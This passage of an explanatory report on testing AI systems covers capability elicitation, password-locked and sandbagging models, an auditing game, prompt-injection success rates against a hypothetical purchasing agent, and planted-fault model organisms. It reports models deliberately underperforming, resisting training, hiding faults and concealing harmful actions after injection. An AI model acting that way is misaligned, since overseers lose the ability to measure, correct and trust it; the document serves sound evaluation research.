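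Fine-tuning on the task is the strongest check, and at least one developer has based a release decision partly on it. OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download and retrain, in August 2025. Before the release, OpenAI trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. The biology training included web browsing, and the hacking training used exercises in breaking into systems. The retrained model still scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model that was itself below the company's "High" risk level in both fields. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that an internal advisory group reviewed the tests and agreed that the retrained model hadn't reached that level.

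A low score after fine-tuning on many examples is much better evidence of inability than a low score on an ordinary prompt, because the test covers what a well-equipped attacker could do with the weights. But that much training can teach a model new skills as well as reveal old ones. This hardly matters if the score stays low, since the model can't do the task even with some teaching, but if the score rises, the testers don't know how much of the ability was there before. Using very few examples reduces the problem, because the model can learn less from them.

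### Testing elicitation on models with hidden abilities

A method that raises a model's score might still have missed most of what the model can do, and testers normally can't tell. Greenblatt and colleagues got around this by hiding abilities on purpose. They trained models of about seven billion parameters, small even then, to answer well only if the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They measured each model's true ability by testing it with the password, then tried to recover that ability without the password in programming, mathematics, criticism of faulty code and multiple-choice questions.

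Fine-tuning usually recovered the hidden performance. When the answer was a long text, a single good example was often enough to recover most of it. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because each answer carries so little information. When the examples came from a weaker model, the locked model ended up better than the weaker one but often far below its own true ability, however many examples it had. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens an evaluation in which Anthropic tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities after training it on examples from an earlier Claude.

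Reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and training strengthens the successful ones, needs no examples. It recovered most of the locked model's ability to program and to criticize code, but it did worse in mathematics because the model's first answers were so bad that training had few successes to strengthen. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that a password is a simple rule, and that abilities hidden for other reasons may be harder to bring out.

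*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) compared several techniques on models of this kind. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck et al., 2026) summarizes the result as methods based on fine-tuning generally working better than prompting. More recent experiments on the same test models had less clear-cut results. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad et al., 2026) tried the usual methods on two locked versions of a Mistral model. One had only a password lock, and the other had also undergone "circuit breaking", which disrupts a model's internal processing when the password is missing.

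| Method | Accuracy, password lock only | Accuracy, with circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 26.8% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer for it | 57.0% | 60.8% |
| Fine-tuning all the weights (mean of five runs) | 28.2% | 58.4% |
| Adding random noise to the weights (mean of five runs) | 15.6% | 0.0% |

Fine-tuning was much worse than five worked examples on one version and much better on the other. Results were similarly inconsistent for models that were instructed to underperform instead of being locked. Worked examples raised Qwen3-32B's score on a general-knowledge test by 46 points and lowered Mistral-24B's by 9. Fine-tuning also varied widely between runs, averaging 63.6% on Qwen3-32B with a spread of about 19 points either way. A tester who tried one method once could easily have concluded that the ability was absent. It is sensible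 to try several methods, repeat the training, and use the best confirmed result as the estimate of the model's ability.

Training meant to reveal a hidden ability can damage that ability. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, tested whether models would report flaws in computer code. Their original model found 71.2% of the hard flaws. A password-locked version found 0.7% when asked plainly, 39.2% after another model had pressed it for ten turns, and 61.4% after very brief training on answers from a weaker model that found only about 8%. But the same training cut the original model's rate to 23.5%. Testers who train a system that isn't hiding anything may therefore damage its ability and wrongly conclude that it never had it. They can guard against this by checking the model on other tasks before and after the training.

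Finke and colleagues also trained a model to resist elicitation. No method in their main comparison got it to report more than 7.8% of the hard flaws, even though its private reasoning identified them about as often as the original model's did. Much longer training eventually raised the rate to 40%. Jang and colleagues trained models to resist reinforcement learning by avoiding the actions it would have rewarded, though fine-tuning on correct examples soon recovered their abilities. Their result is relevant to OpenAI's test of gpt-oss, which relied on reinforcement learning. Nothing suggests that gpt-oss resisted training, and the models in both studies did so because researchers had trained them to. But the studies show that a score that stays flat after training doesn't by itself prove that a model lacks the ability.

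### The auditing game on sandbagging

These experiments measured how much ability a method recovers from a model the researchers know is hiding it. Testers face a harder problem when they don't know which models are sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test of ability). Taylor and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, studied this problem with a game in which a red team prepared five models and a blue team had to work out which were sandbagging and on which tests.

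Two of the five models underperformed on purpose. Cedar imitated a much smaller model on many tests unless the prompt contained a password, and Oak underperformed only on hacking exercises. The red team gave two of the three honest models odd habits, such as switching languages or using many double negatives, to attract suspicion. The third honest model, Yew, was a small model that the red team had padded to look larger.

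The blue team first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity, but couldn't train them. It judged only one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three honest models and would have deployed only Cedar. Cedar's mistakes looked like those of a weak model because the red team had trained it on a weak model's answers. Changing the prompt didn't expose Cedar, because some honest models improved more than it did. The team suspected Yew largely because it expected a model of Yew's apparent size to do better.

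Measurements of Cedar's internal activity pointed to deception, but they also reacted to harmless double negatives in other models, and the blue team didn't trust them. Methods that rely only on what a model writes couldn't separate sandbagging from ordinary weakness in this game. These methods had worked better in a practice round with cruder sandbaggers, one of which sometimes made obviously intentional mistakes.

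In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. It fine-tuned them on one correctly answered test question, and Cedar's scores rose sharply on many tests. The team identified Cedar and cleared one of the honest models, which brought it to two correct out of five. It ran out of time before training Oak on the hacking exercises. When the researchers trained Oak this way after the game, one example raised its score by about 35 points.

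That rise was much larger than the ability Oak had been hiding, since the password raised its score by only 13 points. Honest models improved too, in one case by 10 points on difficult science questions, so a jump after training is weak evidence of sandbagging. This matters less for interpreting a failed attack than it did for the blue team. The company needs to know whether Harbor can edit a supplier's record, and it can learn that without knowing whether an earlier low score was deliberate. Taylor and colleagues similarly recommend that, for now, developers concentrate on removing possible sandbagging by training on the test task.

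The training has to use the task being tested, because training on other tasks doesn't always help. Training Cedar on one kind of question improved most of its other scores, but training Oak on reasoning or programming questions did not improve its hacking score. If Harbor's developer wants to know whether Harbor can change account numbers, they can't rely on training it to fill in other forms.

This evidence comes from a few models with artificial locks, and Taylor and colleagues caution that abilities might be harder to elicit from models with their own reasons for sandbagging. Such models might also be easier to catch if they had to reason about sandbagging in writing. For Harbor, poor prompting and setup faults are much more likely explanations of a low score than sandbagging, because nobody has trained it to hide its skill at purchasing work and it has no obvious reason to do so. Sandbagging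 is a more likely explanation when a test's result could lead a developer to restrict or retrain the model.

### When the tasks are too easy to set a limit

Putting an upper limit on a system's ability requires both good elicitation and tasks hard enough for the system to fail. In June 2026, METR published a summary of its pre-release tests of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model. To get a quick upper bound, METR gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks, including some in research and development. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's tests. It still sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on a separate open-ended research task it made poor choices about which measures of success to pursue.

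METR could not set an upper bound from these results, and wrote that it would need more hard tasks to do so by testing alone. It still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. METR based this judgment on the general trend in capabilities, what it knew of earlier models and a small amount of information from Anthropic. The judgment is a reasonable forecast rather than a measured failure, and METR said that a more confident assessment would need more time, tests and information.

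Harbor's testers are in a better position in one respect, because their task is hard enough. They care about one specific action, and Harbor fails at it 98 times in 100. Their uncertainty comes from the elicitation and the small number of successes.

### What two successes in 100 can explain

The two successes show that Harbor has some ability to change an account number, so it would be wrong to write that it "cannot". If it starts the attacker's task on 120 of every 300 pages and finishes 2% of the tasks it starts, an attacker who plants the text on 1,000 pages can expect about eight stolen accounts.

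In the test, however, Harbor finished none of the 120 attempts it began. One might take this as a sign of late resistance. To see how strong the sign is, suppose that Harbor never stops by choice and that each attempt succeeds independently with a probability of 2%. The expected number of completions is then 120 × 0.02 = 2.4. The probability of none at all is

(1 − 0.02)^120 ≈ 0.09

So an agent with no late resistance would match Harbor's result, zero completions in 120 attempts, about 9% of the time. If Harbor deliberately abandoned half of the attempts it could have completed, the probability of zero completions would be about 30%, and if it abandoned all of them, 100%. The result is weak evidence of some late resistance, but it doesn't rule out there being none, and it gives little idea how much there is. Harbor's lack of skill would have stopped about 118 of the 120 attempts whatever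 its intentions.

Even the 9% is unreliable, because it assumes we know the true competence rate. Two successes in 100 attempts give an exact 95% confidence interval of 0.24% to 7.0% for that rate, assuming only that the attempts are independent and have the same chance of success.

| True competence rate | Expected completions in 120 attempts | Probability of none without late resistance |
|---|---|---|
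| 0.24% (low end of the interval) | 0.3 | 75% |
| 2% (the estimate) | 2.4 | 9% |
| 7.0% (high end of the interval) | 8.4 | 0.02% |

If the true success rate is at the low end of the range, zero completions are what we would expect from an agent that never resists. At the high end, they would be almost impossible without late resistance or some other difference between the attacks and the open requests. The testers can avoid choosing a rate by comparing the two sets of runs directly. The 220 attempts produced two successes, both among the 100 open requests. If the successes had fallen at random among the attempts, this would have happened 21% of the time. By this measure, chance could easily explain why none of the attacked runs succeeded.

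More open requests would narrow the range, but not enough. If Harbor succeeded in 20 of 1,000, the interval would shrink to roughly 1.2% to 3.1%, and the probability of seeing no completions from a fully compliant agent could still be anywhere from about 2% to 23%. Harbor's low competence is the main obstacle. If it had completed 60 of the 100 open requests, the testers would have expected 72 completed thefts from the 120 attempts, and finding none would have been strong evidence that something other than a lack of ability had stopped it.

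## Estimating what would happen if the missing ability arrived

The company expects the next version of Harbor to be much better at using the payments system, and it wants to know how the 300 attacks would go against that version. Suppose the new version completes 60 of 100 open requests to change a supplier's account number. If it starts the attacker's task as often as the present version does, it will make 120 attempts and complete 72 of them:

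attack success rate = 0.90 × 0.44 × 0.60 ≈ 0.24

The rate would rise from 0% to 24% even though Harbor had become no more likely to act on a stranger's text. If the new version completed every open request, the rate would reach 40%, the share of all attacks in which Harbor engages and the most that better competence alone could produce.

This projection assumes that the new version engages with planted text as often as the old one, and that once it starts the attacker's task, it completes that task as often as it completes the same task for a manager. Testers can examine these assumptions in three ways before the new version is ready.

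| Method | What the testers do | What they assume |
|---|---|---|
| Supply the missing step | Give the present version a hint, a tool, a person's help or a script for the part it can't do | An agent that can do the step unaided will behave like one that had help |
| Raise the reasoning effort | Let the same model reason for longer | Longer reasoning changes behavior in the way a better model would |
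| Compare models | Run the same attacks on models of rising ability | The models' results differ because of their ability and not their training |

### Supplying the missing step

Unlike elicitation, this method adds to what Harbor can do. The testers can take the 120 runs in which Harbor opened the payments system for the attacker, restart each one from that moment, and add a tool that changes an account number in a single call. They don't tell Harbor to use it. If Harbor calls the tool with the attacker's number, only a lack of skill had prevented the theft in that run. If it goes back to comparing prices, a more skilled Harbor might also have stopped before the theft.

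The help can change what the agent does. If a staff member opens the right form during a run, Harbor may reasonably take that as permission to fill it in. A tool labeled "change bank details" could instead make Harbor more cautious than a screen full of buttons would. A small hint about where to find the form distorts the test less, but Harbor may still be unable to finish. Whatever help the testers choose, they should also give it to Harbor in the manager's open requests, to learn how often Harbor succeeds with the help when nobody is attacking.

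*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the hijacking competition that CAISI reported on. Each scenario began with a prepared conversation in which the agent had already opened the email, file or web page that held the attack. The attacker knew exactly which action the agent had to take, and the action was always close to what the agent was already doing, such as marking an email as read. The agent had little chance to get lost, so lack of ability probably explains few of the failed attacks. Success rates still ranged only from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

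In most scenarios, an attack counted toward these rates only if the agent's last message also hid what it had done. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those passed the concealment check. About a quarter of Claude Opus 4.5's harmful attempts passed, which implies that it took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts, four times its published rate. A model that got better at writing innocent-looking summaries could therefore have a higher attack success rate without taking any more harmful actions.

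A script is the most extreme form of help because it replaces the agent. The 12 scripts in *ceLLMate* effectively set engagement and completion to 100%, so the result applies to any future agent behind the same layer of software, but only for actions that the layer forbids. In that test, the user had asked the agent to comment on an issue or upvote it, and the layer allowed it to read and write issues and little else. The scripts tried actions outside those permissions, such as deleting projects and creating access tokens. *ceLLMate* points out that the layer can't prevent the misuse of an action it permits. Harbor's purchasing staff will want the new version to edit supplier records, and a layer that allowed this would also allow the attacker's edit unless it had a narrower rule, such as asking a person to confirm every change of bank details.

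### Raising the reasoning effort

Many recent models have a setting for how long they reason before acting. Raising it can make a model more capable without retraining, so testers can see how the model behaves with more ability while its safety training stays the same.

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *When Coding Agents Get Arms*, did this with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which controlled a simulated robot arm by writing code. They used 36 tasks of three kinds. Some were ordinary requests that were dangerous in the scene, such as wiping an object with a wet cloth when the object was a bare memory module. In others, the user openly asked for something harmful. In the rest, an outsider had hidden instructions in an email, a software update or the output of the robot's driver. People watched a video of each run and labeled whether the model caused the harm, refused, or tried and failed. The counts below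 come from the published percentages, which imply that one task is missing at high effort.

| Kind of task | Harm done, low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request in a dangerous scene | 12 of 17 | 13 of 17 | 16 of 17 |
| Harmful request from the user | 4 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 7 of 7 |
| Hidden instructions | 10 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 10 of 11 |
| All tasks | 26 of 36 (72%) | 27 of 36 (75%) | 33 of 35 (94%) |

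GPT-6 Astra never refused at any setting, so all ten of its failures at low effort were attempts that went wrong, for instance because the model handled the arm badly. At high effort it failed only twice. Four of the low-effort failures were on harmful user requests, and a tester who credited them to safety training would have been wrong about all four.

The sample is small, and almost all of the rise came between medium and high effort. If the runs were independent, a difference as large as 26 of 36 versus 33 of 35 would arise by chance about 2% of the time. The rate for hidden instructions, the kind of attack Harbor faces, didn't rise, but it was already above 80% and had little room to. Some of those attacks also needed little skill, because Sun and Zhang counted an attack on the robot's settings as successful once the agent had saved the attacker's values, whether or not the arm moved.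 Harbor's attacks resemble the harmful drawing tasks in one important way, since the agent needs some skill to finish them.

More reasoning can also change whether an agent goes along with an attack at all. After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,449 successful attacks against two variants of the model Kimi K2. The attacks worked 30% of the time on the variant that reasons before answering and 35% of the time on the one that doesn't. Contestants had developed some of these attacks against the reasoning variant and none against the other, which should have made the reasoning variant look worse. Its real advantage may therefore be larger than five percentage points, although the variants may also differ in their training.

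Harbor's testers should therefore measure engagement and competence separately at each level of effort. Even a modest gain in competence would make late resistance easier to detect. At 15% competence, for instance, the testers would expect 18 thefts from 120 attempts.

### Comparing models of different ability

A direct way to predict how a more capable agent would behave is to attack one that already exists. Several groups have compared models this way, and their results conflict.

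In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harmful Behaviors*, Nöther, Singla and Radanovic (2025) found that more capable models were easier to attack. They built five teams of AI agents for work such as planning trips and writing software, and secretly instructed one agent in each team to get the others to do something harmful. The attacker succeeded 68% of the time when the team ran on Llama 8B and 82% when it ran on the larger Llama 70B. The rates were 62% for GPT-4o-mini and 76% for GPT-4.1. Attacks also tended to succeed more often on models whose ordinary work an AI judge rated more highly.

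However, the attacking agent ran on the same model as its targets, so a better model also meant a better attacker. The study's other experiments help separate the two effects because they replaced the attacking agent with a fixed text. When that text was in the user's request, the rates were 52% for the smaller Llama and 64% for the larger one. When it was in a tool's output, as in Harbor's case, they were 28% and 31%. The gap between the two models was therefore 12 points in the first case and 3 in the second, down from 14 with the attacking agent, so the attacker's skill may account for some of the original gap. Qwen3, a model trained to reason, was a large exception to the trend. It had the lowest overall rate, 40%, even though its 95% in travel planning was the highest of any model there.

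The hijacking competition gives weak evidence for the opposite trend. Dziemian and colleagues found a correlation of −0.31 between attack success and scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. With 13 models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.74 to 0.29, so more capable models could be much safer or slightly less safe. Attacks succeeded less often against the more capable Claude models: 1.3% for Haiku 4.5, 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.5. But Haiku ran with reasoning on and the other two with it off, so ability wasn't the only difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the science questions, yet attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against one and 4.8% against the other. Dziemian and colleagues concluded that a model's family and training matter more than its raw ability. They note that this agrees with an earlier competition, described in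 *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models.

Studies can disagree about which of the same two models resists attacks better. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) had 19 models carry out long command-line jobs, with attacks planted in files and program output. Attacks succeeded 26.3% of the time against GPT-5 and 8.4% against the smaller GPT-5-Nano. But in *Agent Against Agent* (2026), which used an automated attacker, GPT-5 resisted attacks better than GPT-5-Nano did.

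Differences in the agents' tasks may explain part of this conflict. One of the two test sets in *Agent Against Agent* came from the competition, where the agent is given the attack directly. In *INFUSE*, the agent has to take steps to reach the planted text, and models that took more steps when nobody was attacking also had higher attack success rates (a correlation of about 0.5). A small model that gives up early would encounter fewer attacks and act on fewer of them. But Nguyen and colleagues found no such relation among the runs of a single model, so the number of steps can't be the whole explanation.

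A newer version from the same developer isn't reliably safer. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that automated jailbreaks succeeded 5.76% of the time against Opus 4.8, 2.72% against Fable 5 and 8.19% against Fable 5.1, the newest of the three. The testers used a different attacking model against Fable 5.1, which could account for some or all of the increase.

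Comparisons of reasoning models with similar models that don't reason have the same problem of uneven pairs. Krishna, Rastogi and Galinkin (2025), in *Weakest Link in the Chain*, tested three pairs and found an average attack success rate of 42.5% for the reasoning models and 45.5% for the others, but some differences within pairs were much larger. Against one automated attack, the rate rose from 3.7% without reasoning to 81.5% with it for DeepSeek's models, but fell from 48.1% to 25.9% for the Llama pair. The Llama pair was a model from Meta and a smaller one released by NVIDIA, so the two differed in size and developer as well as reasoning.

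#### Ability at the user's task

An agent's skill at its ordinary work may affect how well it resists attacks, as well as its ability to carry them out. In *Mobile Probe*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) attacked three agents that operate Android phones. Attacks succeeded more often on the tasks that each agent failed when nobody was attacking it than they did overall.

| Agent | Attack success, all tasks | Attack success, tasks the agent otherwise failed |
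|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.1% | 90.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model for screen actions | 86.3% | 97.2% |
| GUI-Owl 1.5 8B | 85.1% | 87.4% |

The researchers suggest, as Chen and colleagues did, that a struggling agent is more inclined to follow the instructions it finds. If so, Harbor might engage with fewer attacks if it got better at comparing prices. Another explanation is how the attacks were scored. In about a third of the cases, the attacker's goal was to stop the agent from completing the user's task, and when these attacks used planted text, a failed task counted as a success for the attacker. An agent that was going to fail anyway would raise the attack success rate in those cases even if it ignored the attack.

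The same study shows that comparing models with weak attacks can be misleading. Attacks that people had written for older benchmarks succeeded 34.5% of the time against GUI-Owl, a small model that runs on a phone, and 6.8% of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the researchers' system revised each attack in response to the agent's behavior, the success rate was 85.1% against both. A tester who used only the older attacks might have wrongly concluded that Gemini, the more capable model, was five times as safe. After a successful attack, Gemini also finished the user's original task more often than GUI-Owl (68% versus 46%), so its user would have been less likely to notice that anything was wrong.

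#### Why the comparisons disagree

Developers tend to improve a model's abilities and its safety training at the same time, and the two can have opposite effects on attack success. Suppose an old model starts 60% of attackers' tasks and finishes 20% of those, while its successor starts 20% and finishes 60% of those. Both have an attack success rate of 12%, so a researcher who compared only the final rates would wrongly conclude that ability made no difference. Without the added safety training, the successor would have started 60% of the tasks and had a success rate of 36%.

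A weak correlation across models therefore isn't evidence that gaining the missing ability can be harmless. The correlation reflects differences between developers and changes in training as well as the effect of ability, and nobody has measured how much each contributes. For Harbor, the most informative comparison would be between models from one developer with similar safety training, run in Harbor's own scaffold, with engagement and completion recorded separately.

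### When the attack itself causes the inability

An agent can also fail because the attack has made it less capable. Jailbreaks are often elaborate, and a model that follows one may do worse work than it would if asked plainly. The model would then appear to lack an ability that it has when it isn't jailbroken.

In May 2026, Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic measured this loss in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*. They gave five Claude models multiple-choice questions on biology and other sciences, first without a jailbreak and then with each of 28 jailbreaks. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking and kept the best score, because a determined attacker would do the same.

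| Model | Average share of its normal score lost | Average loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33.1% | 20.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 7.7% | 7.1 |

The loss shrank as the models became more capable, although the decline wasn't steady on two of the five sets of questions. Opus 4.6 also had more time to think than the other models, which may partly explain its small loss. On every set of questions, it scored higher on average under jailbreaks than Sonnet 4.5 did without them. The strongest jailbreak lowered its score by only about 2%. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on this loss when they argue that a model is safe, which rules out one kind of inability argument.

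The loss may be larger for agents, since a distraction that hardly affects a quiz answer could ruin a long task. Across all the models, the loss averaged 21.8% on the questions that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on those that needed the least. In a preliminary test on an agentic task, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training lost 40%.

A competence rate measured on open requests can therefore overstate the competence of an agent under attack. If the planted text reduced the new Harbor's competence by 40%, it would complete 36% of its attempts instead of 60%, and the projection would fall from 72 thefts to 43. With a 7.7% reduction, the projection would be about 66. Harbor's attackers use a plain instruction, which probably reduces competence less than an elaborate jailbreak would. The company shouldn't count on the reduction lasting, because the same upgrades that raise competence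 are likely to shrink it.

### A range for Harbor

Harbor's testers now check the two assumptions behind the figure of 24%. To find out whether Harbor finishes what it starts, they restart the 120 engaged runs with the one-call tool. Harbor changes the account number in 90 of them. In the other 30 it returns to the price comparison without calling the tool, even though it uses the tool correctly in all 100 of the manager's open requests. About a quarter of the attempts therefore stop for some reason other than a lack of skill. The reason might be late resistance, as may have occurred in *ANGLER*, or an unclear instruction from the attacker. If the new version behaves the same way, it will complete 75% of the 72 attempts it has the skill to finish, which is 54 thefts, or 18% of all attacks.

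To examine engagement, the testers put two models more capable than Harbor's into its scaffold and give them the 270 pages on which Harbor had encountered the planted text. One model starts the attacker's task on 60 of the pages and the other on 180. Nobody knows which model the new version will resemble, so the testers calculate the result for both, again using a competence rate of 60%.

| Pages on which the new version engages | Thefts if it never stops by choice | Thefts if it carries through 75% |
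|---|---|---|
| 60 of 270 | 36 (12%) | 27 (9%) |
| 120 of 270, as now | 72 (24%) | 54 (18%) |
| 180 of 270 | 108 (36%) | 81 (27%) |

The percentages are shares of all 300 attacks and range from 9% to 36%. They depend much more on the assumptions than on chance variation in the original test. Harbor engaged with 120 of the 300 attacks, and the 95% interval for that rate is about 34% to 46%, which would put the 24% projection between 21% and 27%. How often Harbor reaches the planted text also has a small effect. Jin and colleagues found that with attacks in fixed positions, the small phone agent missed the planted text in 22.9% of tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro missed it in 13.3%, so a more capable Harbor will probably reach more of it. If it reached all 300 texts and nothing else changed, the projection would be 27%.

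The true rate could still fall outside the range. If the upgrade included training that cut engagement to 5%, close to the highest rate that Huang and colleagues measured for GPT-6.1 Sol, there would be about eight thefts, or 3%. The company can't assume such an improvement before anyone has measured it. If the new version engaged on 180 pages and completed 90% of open requests, there could be as many as 162 thefts, or 54%.

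All these figures also hold only if the attacker keeps using the same planted text. With the phone agents, revising the attacks raised their success rate against Gemini 3.1 Pro from 7% to 85% with no change in the agent's ability, which suggests that this assumption could matter more than anything else in the projection.

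## Testing the safety test with planted faults

The projected theft rates for the next version of Harbor are based on the test's finding that Harbor acted for the attacker on 120 of 300 pages. These rates are too low if the test missed other runs where Harbor did so, or if Harbor has a weakness that none of the pages exposed. Testers can find out how much a test misses by running it on a system with a planted fault and checking whether the test detects it. This is called a positive control.

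Programmers have checked their tests by planting faults since the 1970s. They also worked out how a fault can stay hidden from a test, and one of the ways closely resembles what happens when an agent lacks the skill to finish an attacker's task.

### Mutation testing in software

Programmers check a program with a test suite, a set of inputs paired with the outputs they expect. Mutation testing checks the suite itself. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small deliberate change, such as a plus sign in place of a minus sign, and runs the suite on every copy. The suite "kills" a mutant if any test gives a different result on it than on the original. Otherwise the mutant survives. Jia and Harman's *An Analysis and Survey of the Development of Mutation Testing* (2011) traces the idea to a student paper that Richard Lipton wrote in 1971.

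The planted changes are tiny, while real faults can be large and complex. In *Hints on Test Data Selection*, DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978) argued that tiny faults are still useful because of what they called the coupling effect: tests that uncover simple errors often uncover much more complex ones too. Later experiments support this, at least for faults that combine several small changes. Jia and Harman describe one in which tests written to kill the single-change mutants of some small programs also killed over 99% of the mutants with two or three changes.

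The mutation score is the share of planted faults that the suite detects:

mutation score = mutants killed ÷ (mutants made − equivalent mutants)

An equivalent mutant gives the same output as the original program for every possible input, so no test can detect it. For example, if a loop counts up from 0 while the counter is below 10, a mutant that continues while the counter is not equal to 10 stops at the same point. No algorithm can identify every equivalent mutant, so people have to identify some by hand. In the studies that Jia and Harman survey, between 10% and 40% of mutants were equivalent.

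Other mutants survive because the tests are too weak. To kill a mutant, a test has to run the altered line, the altered line has to produce a wrong value, and the wrong value has to affect the output. The function below calculates a delivery charge. It doubles the charge for express delivery and waives it for orders over 100. In the mutant, the line that doubles the charge adds 2 instead.

```
def delivery_charge(base, express, order_total):
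    charge = base
    if express:
        charge = charge * 2      # mutant: charge + 2
    if order_total > 100:
        charge = 0
    return charge
```

| Test input | Charge after the altered line (original, mutant) | Output (original, mutant) | What happened to the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base 5, standard, order of 50 | Line not run | 5, 5 | The test never reached it |
| Base 2, express, order of 50 | 4, 4 | 4, 4 | The test reached it, but the value was right by luck |
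| Base 5, express, order of 200 | 10, 7 | 0, 0 | The value was wrong, but free delivery erased it |
| Base 5, express, order of 50 | 10, 7 | 10, 7 | The output was wrong |

If the tester judges only the output, the last test alone kills the mutant. Judging by output is the original form of mutation testing, now called strong mutation. Howden (1982), in *Weak Mutation Testing and Completeness of Test Sets*, proposed tests that force a faulty statement to act incorrectly while the program runs. In weak mutation, the tester compares the original and the mutant right after the altered line. The express order of 200 then also kills the mutant, because the charge at that point is 7 instead of 10.

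Weak mutation takes less computation because the program doesn't have to run to the end. But it can count a fault as caught even if the fault's effects would never have reached the output. Firm mutation is a compromise in which the tester checks the program's state at some point between the altered line and the output.

### How weakness hides a fault

By analogy, the same three conditions apply to an attack on Harbor.

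| In the program | In the attack on Harbor |
|---|---|
| The test runs the altered line | Harbor reads the hidden text |
| The line produces a wrong value | Harbor starts on the attacker's task |
| The output is wrong | The supplier's account number changes |

A weak agent that tends to obey hidden instructions resembles the express order of 200, because in both cases a later step wipes out the effect of an earlier fault. That step is free delivery for the order and getting lost in the payments system for Harbor. If an agent can't complete the harmful action, no test of final outcomes can detect its tendency to attempt it, however many attacks the test includes. A test that looks at an earlier stage may detect it. Recording engagement is such a test for agents, as weak mutation is for programs.

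The analogy fails for equivalent mutants. Software testers leave them out of the score because no test of the given program could ever reveal them, but an agent's hidden fault becomes visible when the agent becomes more capable. It is as if the company stopped offering free delivery. The altered line would stay the same, but large express orders would now carry the wrong charge. Testers who left such faults out of an agent's score as "equivalent" would be leaving out the ones that an upgrade will expose.

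Engagement is also a less certain sign of harm than a wrong value in a program. When the testers gave Harbor a tool that made the theft easy, Harbor still went back to comparing prices in 30 of the 120 runs. A score based on engagement therefore counts some tendencies that might never lead to a theft. Finally, a mutation tool can produce thousands of mutants that each differ from the original program by one line. Planting a fault in an AI model usually takes a training run, which may change other things about the model.

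### AuditBench's 56 faulty models

Researchers often call planted-fault models "model organisms", after the animals that biologists use in experiments. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, made 56 of them to compare methods of finding hidden faults. Each was a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 faults, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or quietly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each fault in two ways, by training the model on conversations that demonstrated it or on 40,000 invented documents that described it.

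Many of the models then admitted to the fault when asked, which would have made them too easy to catch. The researchers trained them to hide it, either by having them imitate discreet answers or by also penalizing confessions. Combining 14 faults with two ways of planting and two ways of hiding them produced 56 models. In an automated check, every model showed its fault more strongly than the original Llama did.

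An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 was the investigator. It questioned a model until it had written 25,000 tokens (word fragments) and then listed ten guesses about the fault. An investigation succeeded if a judging model found the true fault among the ten. The researchers ran 16 investigations of each model with each set of tools.

| What the investigator had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
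| Chat and honesty steering (changing the model's internal activity to make it more candid) | 22.3% |
| Chat and summaries from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Chat and raw text for the model to continue, with a second AI model writing the text | 58.0% |

Honesty steering made the investigator worse because the steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have. Having the model continue raw text helped only when the second AI model wrote the text. When the investigator had to write the text itself, it never used the tool in two thirds of the runs, and it succeeded no more often than with chat alone.

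Methods with similar overall detection rates can catch different faults. The investigator identified deference to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs with Petri's summaries, compared with 17 with chat alone. For a fault that involved withholding information to protect animals, the figures were 37 with Petri and 60 with chat. Testers should therefore record which planted faults each method catches, because two mediocre methods together may catch more faults than one good method.

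How the faults were planted mattered about as much as which tool was used. Averaged over all the tools, the success rate was 51.3% when the 14 faults were planted with documents and hidden by imitation, and 22.2% when the same faults were planted with demonstrations and hidden with penalties. A benchmark that used only the easier method would have made every tool look better.

None of these rates carries over directly to Harbor. The investigator had to work out what was wrong without knowing what to look for, while Harbor's testers are checking for one known behavior. The investigator could also make nine wrong guesses without penalty, so its success rate doesn't show how often it would report a fault in a model that has none. And all 56 models were capable of showing their faults, so AuditBench doesn't show how well a test works on a model too weak to show its fault.

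### Planted faults that are too easy to find

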